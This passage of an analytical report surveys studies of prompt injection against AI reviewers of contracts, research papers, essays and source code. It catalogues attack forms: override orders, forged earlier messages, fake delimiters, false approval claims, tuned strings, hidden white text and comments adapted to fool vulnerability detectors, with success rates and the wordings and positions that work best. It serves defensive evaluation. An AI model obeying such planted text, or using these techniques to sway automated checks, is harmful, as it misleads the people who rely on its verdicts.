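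The simplest passage is a false statement, for instance that the agreement contains measurable service levels when it has none. Heimann and colleagues exclude bare false assertions from their study and suggest checking each answer against the text it cites. Barach also excludes visible false claims, treating them as a problem of truthfulness rather than injection. Excluding them is a reasonable way to limit a test of guards, but the purchasing manager gets the same incorrect "yes" from a false statement as from an injected order.

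All these passages are hard to separate from ordinary drafting. Lawyers do approve provisions and parties do sign side letters, so honest contracts contain the same sentences. The truth of a particular sentence often depends on something outside the file. A tool that ignored every such statement would also misread honest contracts, because a reviewer should report references to side letters.

Some evidence suggests that models are also more easily misled by false information than by open orders. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) planted passages in synthetic industrial documents, including suppliers' quotations and safety data sheets, and asked five models to turn the documents into structured records. Some passages, which the researchers call overrides, ordered the model to do something other than its task. Others replaced true information with false information.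 The overrides never worked on Claude Sonnet, but the falsifications worked in 45% of trials. On GPT-4o, overrides worked in 30% of trials and falsifications in 100%. Falsification was the most successful of the five types tested in all six tasks, and its lowest success rate was 74%, in procurement.

Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification looks harmless because correcting a wrong value is a normal request, whereas an override openly conflicts with the task. Their falsification passages were therefore still partly instructions, because they included a statement that something was wrong and needed changing. The experiment did not separately test a false figure presented without such a statement.

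The percentages have other limitations. In half of the trials, the researchers added the passage to the end of the prompt, where a supplier cannot write. GPT-4o's 100% must also hold for passages inside the document, but Claude's 45% combines results from both positions. The paper calls this model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in its list and Claude Sonnet 5 in its results, so it is unclear which version scored 45%. A trial counted as a success if a known piece of text appeared in the output, and the researchers did not check whether the rest of the record was right.

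Implausible data can reveal an author's attempt to manipulate the review. In one procurement trial, Claude Sonnet noticed a passage that tried to change a quoted price of $11,040 to one cent. The model kept the true price and reported the attempt in a compliance field. A real supplier would presumably choose a more believable price.

### Strings tuned to a model

Researchers also look for text that changes a model's verdict regardless of what the text means. Most of these experiments attack model judges, which are language models that grade answers to questions. The methods available to an attacker depend on their access to the model.

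With a copy of the model, an attacker can calculate how each change to a string affects the chance of the desired answer, and keep improving the string. Al Masoud and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver, which works this way and succeeded in 89% to 99% of attempts. An attacker who can only submit text and read the result, such as a supplier with its own licence for the buyer's tool, has to search by trial and error. Al Masoud and colleagues also describe an attack of this kind, which repeatedly varied and selected strings and had a 73.8% success rate against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

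Attackers can find some effective phrases without access to the target. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise work by Raina and colleagues, who searched for phrases on a small open model and then used them on larger ones. Phrases as short as four words raised scores on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, whatever the quality of the text they followed. The phrases worked better on judges that scored each text separately than on judges that compared two texts, because a phrase that raises any text's score gives no clear advantage when the judge must choose between two.

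*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that model judges sometimes accept near-empty answers as correct. One judge, General Verifier, accepted a single blank space in 66.8% of cases on a set of mathematics problems. A supplier can't submit a blank contract, so the result doesn't apply directly to contract review, but it shows that a judge can approve something without any content to base the approval on.

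*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tests a more realistic version, in which the judge reads a plausible wrong answer with one token added at the end. Omni-Judge, which is based on Meta's Llama, wrongly approved 58% of these answers. Judges based on the Qwen and Gemma models approved between 0% and 23%. An answer counted as approved if any token from a large pool worked (about 830 tokens for Omni-Judge), so an author who has to choose one token and submit once would succeed less often.

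Contract review differs from these tests in ways that probably help the buyer. The judges in the last two studies compare an answer with a reference, whereas a contract tool looks for a clause. Tuned strings also tend to look like nonsense, which a human reader would notice if the supplier left one visible. A string that depends on exact characters may not survive extraction, since Heimann and colleagues often found stray spaces inside words. Zhang and colleagues found no tuned strings in their résumés, only readable text, but they warn that this could change as applicants become more sophisticated.

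### Where advocacy ends

A supplier is entitled to present its contract well, for example by putting its strongest clause first and describing its terms as fair. If the buyer treats every favourable sentence as an attack, it will flag every contract, so it needs a way to tell persuasion from manipulation.

An obvious criterion is whether the passage is hidden from the human reader, and a court has relied on something close to this. Kancelaria Skarbiec's *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026) describes an August 2026 decision in which a Connecticut court penalised a plaintiff for white text addressed to AI models, even though the text had no effect. The judge reasoned that anything parties say to influence a decision should be said openly, so that the other side can respond.

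Checking a contract for hidden text also flags some innocent text, because scanned contracts often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. That layer only repeats what is visible, so the buyer should check whether the extracted text contains anything that the page does not.

Traps for AI reviewers are harder to classify. Murray found a research paper with a hidden request that any AI reviewer include a particular phrase and otherwise leave its review unchanged, so that the authors could detect AI use. The text is concealed and meant for a model, but it does not ask for a better verdict, so the paper is not a hostile document. Kancelaria Skarbiec still advises parties to a contract never to plant such a trap, because the Connecticut court punished the same act regardless of its purpose. Concealment alone doesn't distinguish a trap from an attack, so a buyer's detector has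 to check what the text requests.

Concealment as a criterion also misses much manipulation, since every template that Heimann and colleagues wrote works in plain view. A second criterion would count text as manipulation if its only function is to act on software. That covers direct overrides, forged messages and clauses requiring a program to record a conclusion. It also covers one of the harmless controls in the same study, a request that any AI reviewer include the agreement's effective date in its summaries. The request is useless to a human reader, but it is for a true fact and restricts no conclusion, and a buyer might be glad of it.

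A supplier can easily get around this criterion by also addressing the passage to people. The drafting note addresses the other side's counsel before it mentions automated tools. A false claim that counsel approved the terms could deceive a person as easily as a model, so its function isn't limited to software either.

A better test is whether the passage would give the buyer's lawyer a reason to change her answer if she knew all the relevant facts. An order to answer "yes" would not, and neither would the claim of approval once she knew that nobody had approved anything. A real uptime guarantee would give her a reason. Last year's uptime figures may make her trust the supplier more, but they don't change what the contract promises, so a tool that returns "yes" because of them has made a mistake.

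This test identifies undeserved verdicts but does not prove intent. The supplier may have included last year's figures to impress a human reader, without thinking about software. It has less of an excuse if it laid them out to look like a commitment. Kancelaria Skarbiec cites Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which forbids a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to a third person, and a comment on the rule under which partly true but misleading statements can amount to misrepresentation. Accurate figures are therefore not a complete defence. The buyer can correct the verdict without settling these questions, and needs evidence of intent only to accuse somebody.

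### A proposal about ordinary-looking prose

Robert Nogacki, founder of the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, has proposed a wider category that he calls "contractual steganography". Steganography means hiding the existence of a message. Nogacki applies the word to visible, grammatical contract language chosen to distort a model's analysis without making a human reader suspicious. He describes four levels: hidden commands, hidden expressions of preference, open expressions of preference, and open signals such as references to authority or market practice. The last two levels contain nothing hidden, and lawyers tend to skim such phrases because they have read them so often.

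Nogacki says this is still his hypothesis and that nobody has tested it on contracts in a controlled experiment. He has withdrawn parts of an earlier version, including a claim that firms using Gemini would get more optimistic assessments than firms using Claude.

His evidence comes from other tasks. He cites Chen and colleagues, who added a fake reference to the weaker of two answers and measured how often judges switched to that answer. GPT-4 did so in 66% of cases and human judges in 37%. He also cites Malhotra and Dawar, who tested models on 100 decisions of the Supreme Court of India. A legally irrelevant appeal to authority changed the verdict in 37% of cases for one model and 33% for another. For the lower rungs he relies on experiments by Collu and colleagues with research papers. Hidden commands had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings, but hidden expressions of preference raised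 them. Because those expressions were hidden and imitated the format of a chat system, they are little evidence of how a visible sentence in a contract would affect a verdict.

The most useful finding for a buyer is that the fake reference in Chen's experiment worked far more often in close cases. It changed GPT-4's preference 40% of the time when the two answers were similar in quality, but only 4% to 9% of the time when they clearly differed. If the same holds for contracts, calling a supplier's service "industry-standard" is unlikely to produce a yes when the contract gives no figure at all. The praise could matter for a clause that promises commercially reasonable efforts to reach 99.9% availability, because lawyers might disagree about whether the buyer could ever prove a breach. A buyer could test this by removing phrases like "industry-standard" and running the review again.

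### The classes applied to the service-level question

The table uses the example of a supplier whose contract has no measurable commitment and who wants the verdict to be yes. The forms come from the work above, adapted to that aim where necessary. The last column assumes that the passage is visible. If the supplier hides it, software that compares the page with the extracted text may also find it.

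| Passage | What it asks for or supplies | Stage it acts on | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | An order to answer "yes" | The model's answer | Anyone who reads the page |
| Forged earlier message | A report that a previous stage verified "yes" | The model's answer | A reader, or a developer who knows the real stages |
| Imitated delimiters | A false end to the contract, then new instructions | The boundary between prompt and contract | Code that searches for the tool's own markers |
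| Drafting note | A claim that the parties settled service levels elsewhere, and a request to record "yes" | The model's answer | A lawyer comparing drafts |
| Clause addressed to software | A contract term requiring "yes" | The model's answer | A lawyer reading that clause |
| Limit on citations | One favourable section as the only source | The choice of evidence, and the human check that relies on it | A lawyer who reads beyond the citation |
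| Out-of-scope declaration | No answer about service levels | The output field, if the buyer accepts blanks | Staff who follow up missing answers |
| Claim of earlier approval | A statement that counsel confirmed the commitments | The model's reading of the facts | The buyer's own counsel |
| Side-letter claim | A statement that the targets are in another document | The model's reading of the facts | Anyone who asks for the letter |
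| Planted data | Figures that nobody has promised to meet | The model's reading of the facts | A lawyer who asks what happens if the supplier misses them |
| Plain false statement | An assertion that measurable commitments exist | The model's reading of the facts | Anyone who looks for the commitment itself |
| Tuned string | Characters that make "yes" more likely | The model's internal calculation | A reader, if the string looks like nonsense |
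| Favourable framing | Praise or authority attached to a borderline clause | The model's judgement of that clause | Possibly nobody, unless the buyer reruns the review without it |

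## Estimating how often verdicts change: essays and research papers

A buyer can learn from a list of passages what to look for, but not how often each one works. Most measurements use research papers and student essays, which researchers can collect in large numbers. Published results range from almost no effect to almost complete control of the verdict, so a buyer needs to know why they differ before using any of them.

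### Two experiments with opposite results

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, used four versions of one urology paper, one without flaws and three with flaws in the methods, results or discussion. They hid a sentence in white type that called the article excellent and recommended accepting it without revision. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed each version 30 times with the sentence and 30 times without it.

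Adding the sentence raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from none to nearly all. Average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude. The share of reviews that identified all the flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. When the researchers used a stricter prompt, Claude and Gemini still accepted every paper. GPT-4o mini accepted almost none, but it asked only for minor revisions and still gave higher scores. *Invisible Text Injection*, the preprint of this study, dates the experiment to May 2025.

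Thirty repeats on one paper show how consistently a model responds to that paper, but not how much its response varies between papers. The acceptance rate for the flawless version also rose from zero to nearly 100%. Accepting that version may be correct, so some of these verdict changes may not be false cleans.

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, found the opposite. The study used 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. Models scored each paper 0, 1 or 2 on five criteria, for a total between 0 and 10. The researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for a rise.

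The experiment used two passages. One was a single sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and give full points, and the other was a long paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions and demanded full points on every criterion. Each passage appeared at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the paper. Each paper was graded ten times in each condition and ten more times as a clean copy, for a total of roughly 40,000 trials.

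The passages raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. They raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points, or nearly two points out of ten.

Gemini 3 Pro's results on the longer papers were a large exception to the average of 2.6. The long paragraph raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points when placed at the beginning or in the middle, but had no effect at the end. Contracts are also long, so a buyer whose tool runs on that model should plan for the larger figure. GPT-4o mini reacted most strongly to passages at the end. The long paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence on the three frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

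GPT-4o mini was tested in both experiments, which allows a rough comparison. Its average score rose by 43% of the full scale in Choi's experiment and by nearly 20% in Wharton's. The use of older models therefore explains much of the disagreement but not all of it, because the same model's score rose about twice as much in Choi's experiment.

### Three figures near 80%

Three other experiments have headline figures between 78% and 86%. They seem to agree, but each one counts something different.

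Torrielli and colleagues ran 5,600 trials on papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. These rates don't measure how often verdicts changed. The instructions included organisers' requests for marker phrases as well as authors' requests for praise, and a trial counted as a success even if the chatbot was told to recommend a paper it would have recommended anyway.

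Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested 15 kinds of passage on 13 models. Their 200 documents included 30 blank conference templates, which no reviewer should accept. The top result was 86.26%, for the open model Mistral Small. The abstract calls this a decision flip rate, but the results table labels it an increase in the acceptance rate, which is a net figure and can differ from the flip rate.

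The figure also covers only the most vulnerable model and the passage that worked best on it. For GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, none of the 15 passages changed the acceptance rate. The largest increase was 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tested these commercial models on only 50 documents, so the true rate could be several per cent even where they measured zero.

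The third figure is 84.4%, from Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*. They uploaded 180 medical manuscripts to four chat products and asked each for a recommendation. They then uploaded the manuscripts again with a hidden instruction asking for the opposite recommendation. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases.

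Most of these changes would have hurt the author. The products had accepted 643 of the 720 clean manuscripts, so the hidden text usually asked for a rejection. An author gains only from a change in the other direction, which was possible in 77 cases and happened in 58:

| Chat product | Clean rejections | Changed to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 27 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 15 |
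| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32 | 15 |
| Total | 77 | 58 (75%) |

Verdicts flipped in the author's favour in 8% of all 720 cases. Both percentages may include some chance changes, because each product reviewed each clean manuscript only once. DeepSeek accepted 177 of the 180 clean manuscripts, so a second review without hidden text might have reversed its three rejections.

### From a higher score to a different verdict

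How many verdicts change when the average score rises depends on the pass mark. Suppose a university requires 7 points out of 10 to pass, a fifth of its essays would get exactly 6, and a planted passage adds one point to 26% of essays and nothing to the rest. The average rises by 0.26 points, as in the Wharton experiment. If the gains fall evenly, 26% of the essays at 6 points now pass, which is about 5% of all essays. Wanjura and colleagues call their average effect negligible for most grading purposes. It would be negligible for a student who gets 6.3 instead of 6.0, but it matters more at a pass mark.

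A score can also rise without changing any verdicts. One of the 15 passages in Sahoo's experiment raised GPT-5-mini's total by an average of 1.84 points out of 35, but the acceptance rate did not change. The increase was about 5% of the scale, twice the pooled Wharton effect. A buyer whose tool applies a cut-off to a score therefore needs to know how many documents score just below the cut-off.

### Reviewers that accept nearly everything

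A passage cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance if the model rejects nothing. Let a be the share of clean papers that the model accepts, and s the share of the remaining papers that the passage turns into acceptances. If the passage never turns an acceptance into a rejection, the flip rate is

flip rate = s × (1 − a)

and the acceptance rate rises by the same amount. A low flip rate can therefore mean that the model resists the passage (s is small) or that it was already accepting almost everything (a is close to 1).

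*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* provides the numbers to tell these apart. The experiment tested ten models on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. It used one passage with praise for the paper and a request for high scores, and another with criticism and a request for low ones. A rating of 6 ("borderline accept") or higher counted as an acceptance. The table shows five of the models, with the flip rate and s calculated from the published acceptance rates.

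| Model | Accepted, clean | Accepted, with praise | Flip rate | s | Accepted, with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 1% | 9% | 42% |

Mistral Medium and Ministral 8B have the same flip rate for different reasons. The passage turned all of Mistral Medium's rejections into acceptances, but there were only about ten of them. It did the same to roughly one in eleven of Ministral's. The critical passage, which argues against the author, cut Mistral Medium's acceptances from 99% to zero, which confirms the difference. A tester who finds a low flip rate can also check whether a critical passage changes the verdict.

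According to the abstract, many models accept more than 95% of clean papers, but only two of the ten in the results table do. Of the human reviewers' ratings, 43% were positive. If the humans were right, an automated reviewer that accepts 99 papers in 100 accepts at least 56 that it should reject, and the planted passage adds one more. For the buyer of such a tool, these wrongly accepted papers are a bigger problem than hostile documents.

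A ceiling may also explain an odd result in Sahoo's experiment. The acceptance rate of Tulu 3, an open model, rose by exactly 35.35 percentage points under 11 of the 15 passages. That would happen if the model accepted 64.65% of the clean papers and every paper containing one of those 11 passages.

The graders' scores started near the middle of the scale, so ceilings don't explain Wharton's small effects. If the purchasing manager's tool correctly answers "no" for most contracts without measurable commitments, a is small and the flip rate is close to s, so a ceiling wouldn't protect her either. When she reads a study of research papers, she should look at s, because the flip rate depends on how generous that study's reviewers were.

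### Older and newer models

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of models, testing 12 on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. They hid an order to ignore previous instructions and write a positive review. An altered font made the order look like a copyright notice at the top of the paper, but the extracted text contained the order itself. They then took the papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10 without the order and counted how many reached 8 with it. The share that did is close to s, with 8 as a high pass mark.

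| Model | Version date | Low-rated papers lifted to 8 or more, by conference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26% to 94% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 12% to 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 7% to 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3% to 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0% to 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 65% to 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 63% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63% to 71% |

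OpenAI's models became much more resistant within two years, while Google's Flash models did not improve at all. The newest model in the table is among the most vulnerable, so newer models are not always more resistant. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their developers' smaller models and both resist well. Among open models, Sahoo and colleagues found that Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, was among the most vulnerable, while the similarly sized Qwen 3, with 30 billion, mostly resisted.

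Part of the GPT-5 family's advantage comes from strict marking. GPT-5.4 rated 88% to 97% of clean papers below 8, and a paper that starts at 4 needs a larger increase to reach 8 than one that starts at 6. But the passage raised the rating by any amount for only 9.5% of the papers GPT-5.4 had rated low, so strict marking doesn't explain most of the model's resistance.

The passage lifted 92% of the ICLR 2023 papers that GPT-4o-mini had rated low, but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. The model, passage and rating scale were the same, and the difference remains unexplained. A buyer cannot assume that a rate measured on one collection of documents holds for another, even with the same tool.

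Li and colleagues also report that the passage softened reviews whose ratings hardly changed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, 39% of low-rated papers received fewer negative comments. This is weak evidence because the number of comments can vary between reviews of the same paper even without the passage, and the comparison doesn't include a second review without the passage to measure that variation.

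In the earlier invented example, a supplier's hidden instruction had to change the verdict more than 60% of the time for the attack to be worth trying. The rates in these tests are above 60% for the Gemini Flash models and far below that for GPT-5.4, so the buyer's choice of model could determine whether the supplier has reason to try it.

### Wording that newer models resist less

The low figures for newer models come mostly from passages meant to override the model's previous instructions. Li and colleagues used an undisguised order to ignore those instructions, and both Wharton passages included a claim to override them. Developers have had years to train their models against orders like these.

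In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared four wordings that researchers had found in real manuscripts. They added each wording in white type to 100 papers from ICLR 2025 and had models rate each paper three times on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in rating.

| What the passage does | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
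| Orders the model to ignore its instructions and be positive | +0.66 | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Tells the model that it should recommend acceptance, and gives reasons | +0.92 | +0.04 | +0.82 |
| Combines the order with the recommendation | +2.80 | +1.91 | +0.20 |
| Sets out in detail how to write a favourable review | +1.38 | +0.67 | +1.24 |

The open order had little effect on GPT-5. Adding such an order to the recommendation reduced the recommendation's effect from 0.82 to 0.20, which suggests that the order made the model more likely to discount the whole passage. The detailed outline, which resembles a conference's guidelines for reviewers, worked best on GPT-5. A test that used only the open order would have made GPT-5 look almost immune and missed a rise of more than one point.

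Differences in wording may also explain why GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave such different results in three experiments:

| | *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* | Li and colleagues | Sahoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Praise and a request for high scores | Order to ignore instructions | 15 different kinds |
| Position | Before the paper's text | Top of the paper | End of the last page |
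| Measure | Papers rated 6 or more | Low-rated papers lifted to 8 or more | Increase in acceptance rate |
| GPT-5-mini | From 54% to 100% | 7% to 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | From 85% to 100% | 65% to 71% | 0% to 4% |

The passage that changed every GPT-5-mini rejection was the mildest one tested and did not tell the model to ignore anything. It came at the start of the message containing the paper, where a model could easily mistake it for the opinion of the person requesting the review. A passage above a paper's title ends up in the same place if a tool sends the extracted text without an introduction. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the wording, the position or the pass mark mattered most, but they do show that GPT-5-mini's susceptibility depends on more than the model itself.

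An author who can test a passage and revise it does better than one who copies someone else's. Zhou and colleagues had a model rewrite the passage after each review, for up to three rounds. Average ratings rose to between 9.75 and 10.00 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and to about 7 for GPT-5, from a clean average of 5.73. The researchers recorded the best rating from any round, which slightly overstates the attack's effect because some of those ratings were high by chance.

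The author doesn't need the buyer's own model for this. Passages refined against GPT-5 raised the average rating to 9.78 on DeepSeek-V3 and 9.12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Transfer to GPT-5 was weaker. Passages refined against Gemini raised GPT-5's ratings by 1.04 points, and those refined against DeepSeek raised them by only 0.15, because the DeepSeek passages were mostly short, undisguised instructions.

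More elaborate wording can also backfire. In Sahoo's experiment, one passage lowered the acceptance rate of the open model Falcon 3 by 33%, and passages that claimed broad support for the paper slightly lowered the scores from GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. An author who plants a passage without testing it may therefore get a worse result than one who plants nothing.

### Position, file format and product

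Results differ on where in a paper a passage works best. Torrielli and colleagues found that early positions had more influence, and Wanjura and colleagues found the same for Gemini 3 Pro. Zhou and colleagues found no difference between the first page, a middle page and the last for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues found that the bottom of the paper was clearly best for Gemini 3 Flash, where the passage raised the scores of 87% of low-rated papers to 8 or more. A buyer therefore can't rely on a rule such as checking the first page more carefully.

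These studies do not establish whether chat products, which ordinary reviewers use, are easier to manipulate than models that developers call directly through a programming interface. The studies by Torrielli and Tomazini used chat products and found large effects, whereas the Wharton team and Li's team found small ones for several models. But the chat experiments also used older models, and none of these studies tested the same model, papers and passage both ways, so the difference could come from the product or the model's age.

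The way a product processes a file clearly affects whether hidden text reaches the model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* includes a small test of this. ChatGPT's website passed white and tiny text from a PDF to the model, but Gemini's did not, apparently because it read an image of the page. Tomazini and colleagues uploaded Word files, and Gemini changed its recommendation in 98% of cases. An author could exploit this difference by choosing the format, so a buyer who tests a tool with PDFs should also test the other formats it accepts.

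### Models that notice a passage and obey it anyway

Wanjura and colleagues found that models which resist a passage almost never report it. The frontier models mentioned the passage in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had one of the smallest changes in score, mentioned it in 0.1%. Models mentioned the short sentence more often than the long paragraph (2.3% against 0.6%), and nearly all the reports concerned passages in the middle of a paper. When a model resists the passage, the buyer gets a correct verdict but rarely learns that the author tried to change it.

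Models report hidden text more often when asked to look for it, but a model that reports the text may still be swayed by it. Tomazini and colleagues repeated their reviews with a prompt that told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it. DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in 61% of manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 99%. Claude Opus 4 reported it in 99% and changed its recommendation in 39%. ChatGPT reported it in none and changed its recommendation in 83%.

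Tomazini and colleagues conclude that the warning made no meaningful difference, since recommendations still changed in 553 of 720 cases. But most of those changes were again from acceptance to rejection. Among the 77 cases where the hidden text favoured the author, changes fell from 58 to 31 (75% to 40%). The warning therefore worked better against self-serving authors than it did overall, although 77 cases is a small sample and 40% is still a high failure rate.

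### Evidence from model judges

Experiments on model judges are more numerous but harder to apply. Al Masoud and colleagues selected 45 of 863 studies for their survey, and only eight of those attack a judge. These eight count different outcomes as success, including higher scores, wrong approvals and wrong choices between two answers, and mostly use models that developers have since replaced. In one of them, attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The survey shows weaknesses across developers and types of judging, but gives no rate that a buyer could use for a current tool.

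*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* is the broadest of the eight. In it, another group, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), ran 15 attacks on 13 models. They count a higher score for a bad answer separately from a preference for the bad answer over a good one, and they warn that the first need not lead to the second. Models built for extended reasoning had no consistent advantage. Reasoning also mattered little in the Wharton experiment, where GPT-5.2 resisted with little reasoning and with none.

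The same group tested a commercial judge on Alibaba Cloud through its public interface. Standard attacks had little effect, but optimised text followed by a long suffix raised the scores substantially. This matches Zhou's results for GPT-5. Resistance to well-known passages is weak evidence of resistance to passages that somebody has refined by trial and error.

### Good writing and untested models

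A model that ignores every planted instruction may still score a better-written document higher. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls such rewriting "paper laundering". The submitting author asks a language model for a single rewrite, hides nothing and breaks no conference rule.

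*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that developers can patch a reviewer's weakness to hidden instructions, whereas rewarding presentation is a flaw in how the reviewer evaluates. That distinction seems right, but presentation should have less effect on a contract tool that answers a narrow question, where polished prose and favourable framing are likely to matter only for borderline clauses.

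None of the models in these experiments is newer than May 2026. Slightly later evidence comes from the NeurIPS organisers' trap for reviewers, which The Transmitter describes as effective, so at least some products still followed hidden text. However, a model that adds a harmless telltale phrase might still refuse to change its recommendation.

For a newer model, a buyer may have only the developer's own figures on prompt injection. These help only if the developer counted a wrong verdict as a successful attack. A test that counts unauthorised actions, such as sending a file or running a command, would record no failure when an isolated contract tool returns a false "yes".

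## Reviewing source code written by an adversary

The natural language in source code mostly has no effect on the program, whereas every sentence of a contract can matter to the verdict. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer skips, and the change description a contributor sends to explain new code isn't part of the program. A reviewer can therefore delete both without altering the program's behaviour, and can also run the program to see what it does.

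A false clean can do harm sooner in software, however, because a project may merge a change (add it to the main program) or install a package as soon as an automatic check passes, whereas a purchasing manager still has to sign a contract after the tool approves it. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that approval by a coding agent, a language model that can read, write and run code, should be enough for most changes. People would decide only on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. This is a position paper and reports no new experiment. If a project followed its proposal, a false clean on a routine change would be enough to let an author put a flaw into the product.

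### Comments that vouch for the code

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one known security flaw. Eight models reviewed the bare code, then the same code with comments claiming, for example, that a security team had approved it or that another system made its input safe. Each model reviewed each version once with the ordinary prompt.

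| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, with comments | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 94% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 92% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 92% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89% | 93% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96% | 92% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 71% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70% | 72% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53% | 58% | 12 | 17 |

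None of these changes is statistically significant. More elaborate comments, such as sign-offs from named reviewers or citations of real standards, did no better on the 30 programs where Thornton tried them. But the experiment could have missed a small effect. If a model had stopped detecting five flaws out of 100 and detected no new ones, the p-value would have been 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

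Thornton also reports 28 "induced misses" across three prompts, meaning flaws that a model found in the bare code but not in the commented version. The ordinary prompt accounts for 14, exactly the number that the five commercial models lost, so the total seems to leave out the 34 losses among the three open models. "Induced" is too strong, because the same five models found 13 other flaws only when the comments were present, so many of the losses could be chance. The best candidate for a real effect is a Java authorisation flaw that three models missed when the same comment was present. A prompt telling the models to distrust comments reduced the 14 misses to 4.

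### Comments written for one detector

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) lets the attacker learn from the detector. The attacker, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, wrote new functions containing a null-pointer dereference, a bug in which a program uses a memory address that may be empty and can crash. The code had to build and pass any tests the project had. A detector then reviewed the function and explained its verdict.

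The attacker read the explanation, picked out the assumption behind the verdict and wrote a comment contradicting it. If the detector flagged an address as possibly empty, the attacker would write that another part of the program always fills it. The attacker tried ten styles of comment, including a plain note, a step-by-step security analysis and a made-up report from a checking tool. If all ten failed, it rewrote the comments for up to five rounds, using the detector's new explanations.

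For comparison, the researchers tried one fixed sentence stating that the address was not empty. The percentages below are shares of the flaws each detector had found without a comment.

| Detector | Underlying model | Flaws found, of 125 | Hidden by the fixed sentence | Hidden by the first ten comments | Hidden after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 115 | 10.5% | 81.7% | 97.4% |
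| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 113 | 6.3% | 62.8% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 111 | 2.6% | 43.2% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 105 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |

The successful comments made claims about things outside the code shown to the detector. OpenVul, for instance, cited a made-up verification report as its reason for calling a function safe. In VulTrial, several models debate each flaw, and the model assigned to defend the code repeated the attacker's claim to the others. The attack also worked on another kind of memory flaw, hiding between 73% and 100% of those each detector had found.

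### How much adaptation explains

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count missed flaws. Thornton subtracts gains in detection from losses, whereas Wu and Nita-Rotaru count only losses, as a share of the flaws originally found. By the second measure, Thornton's comments hid about 3% of the flaws that the commercial models had found (14 of 439) and 17% of those that the open models had found (34 of 195). The fixed sentence in ALIBI hid between 3% and 17%. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the effect of comments that nobody has adapted to a detector.

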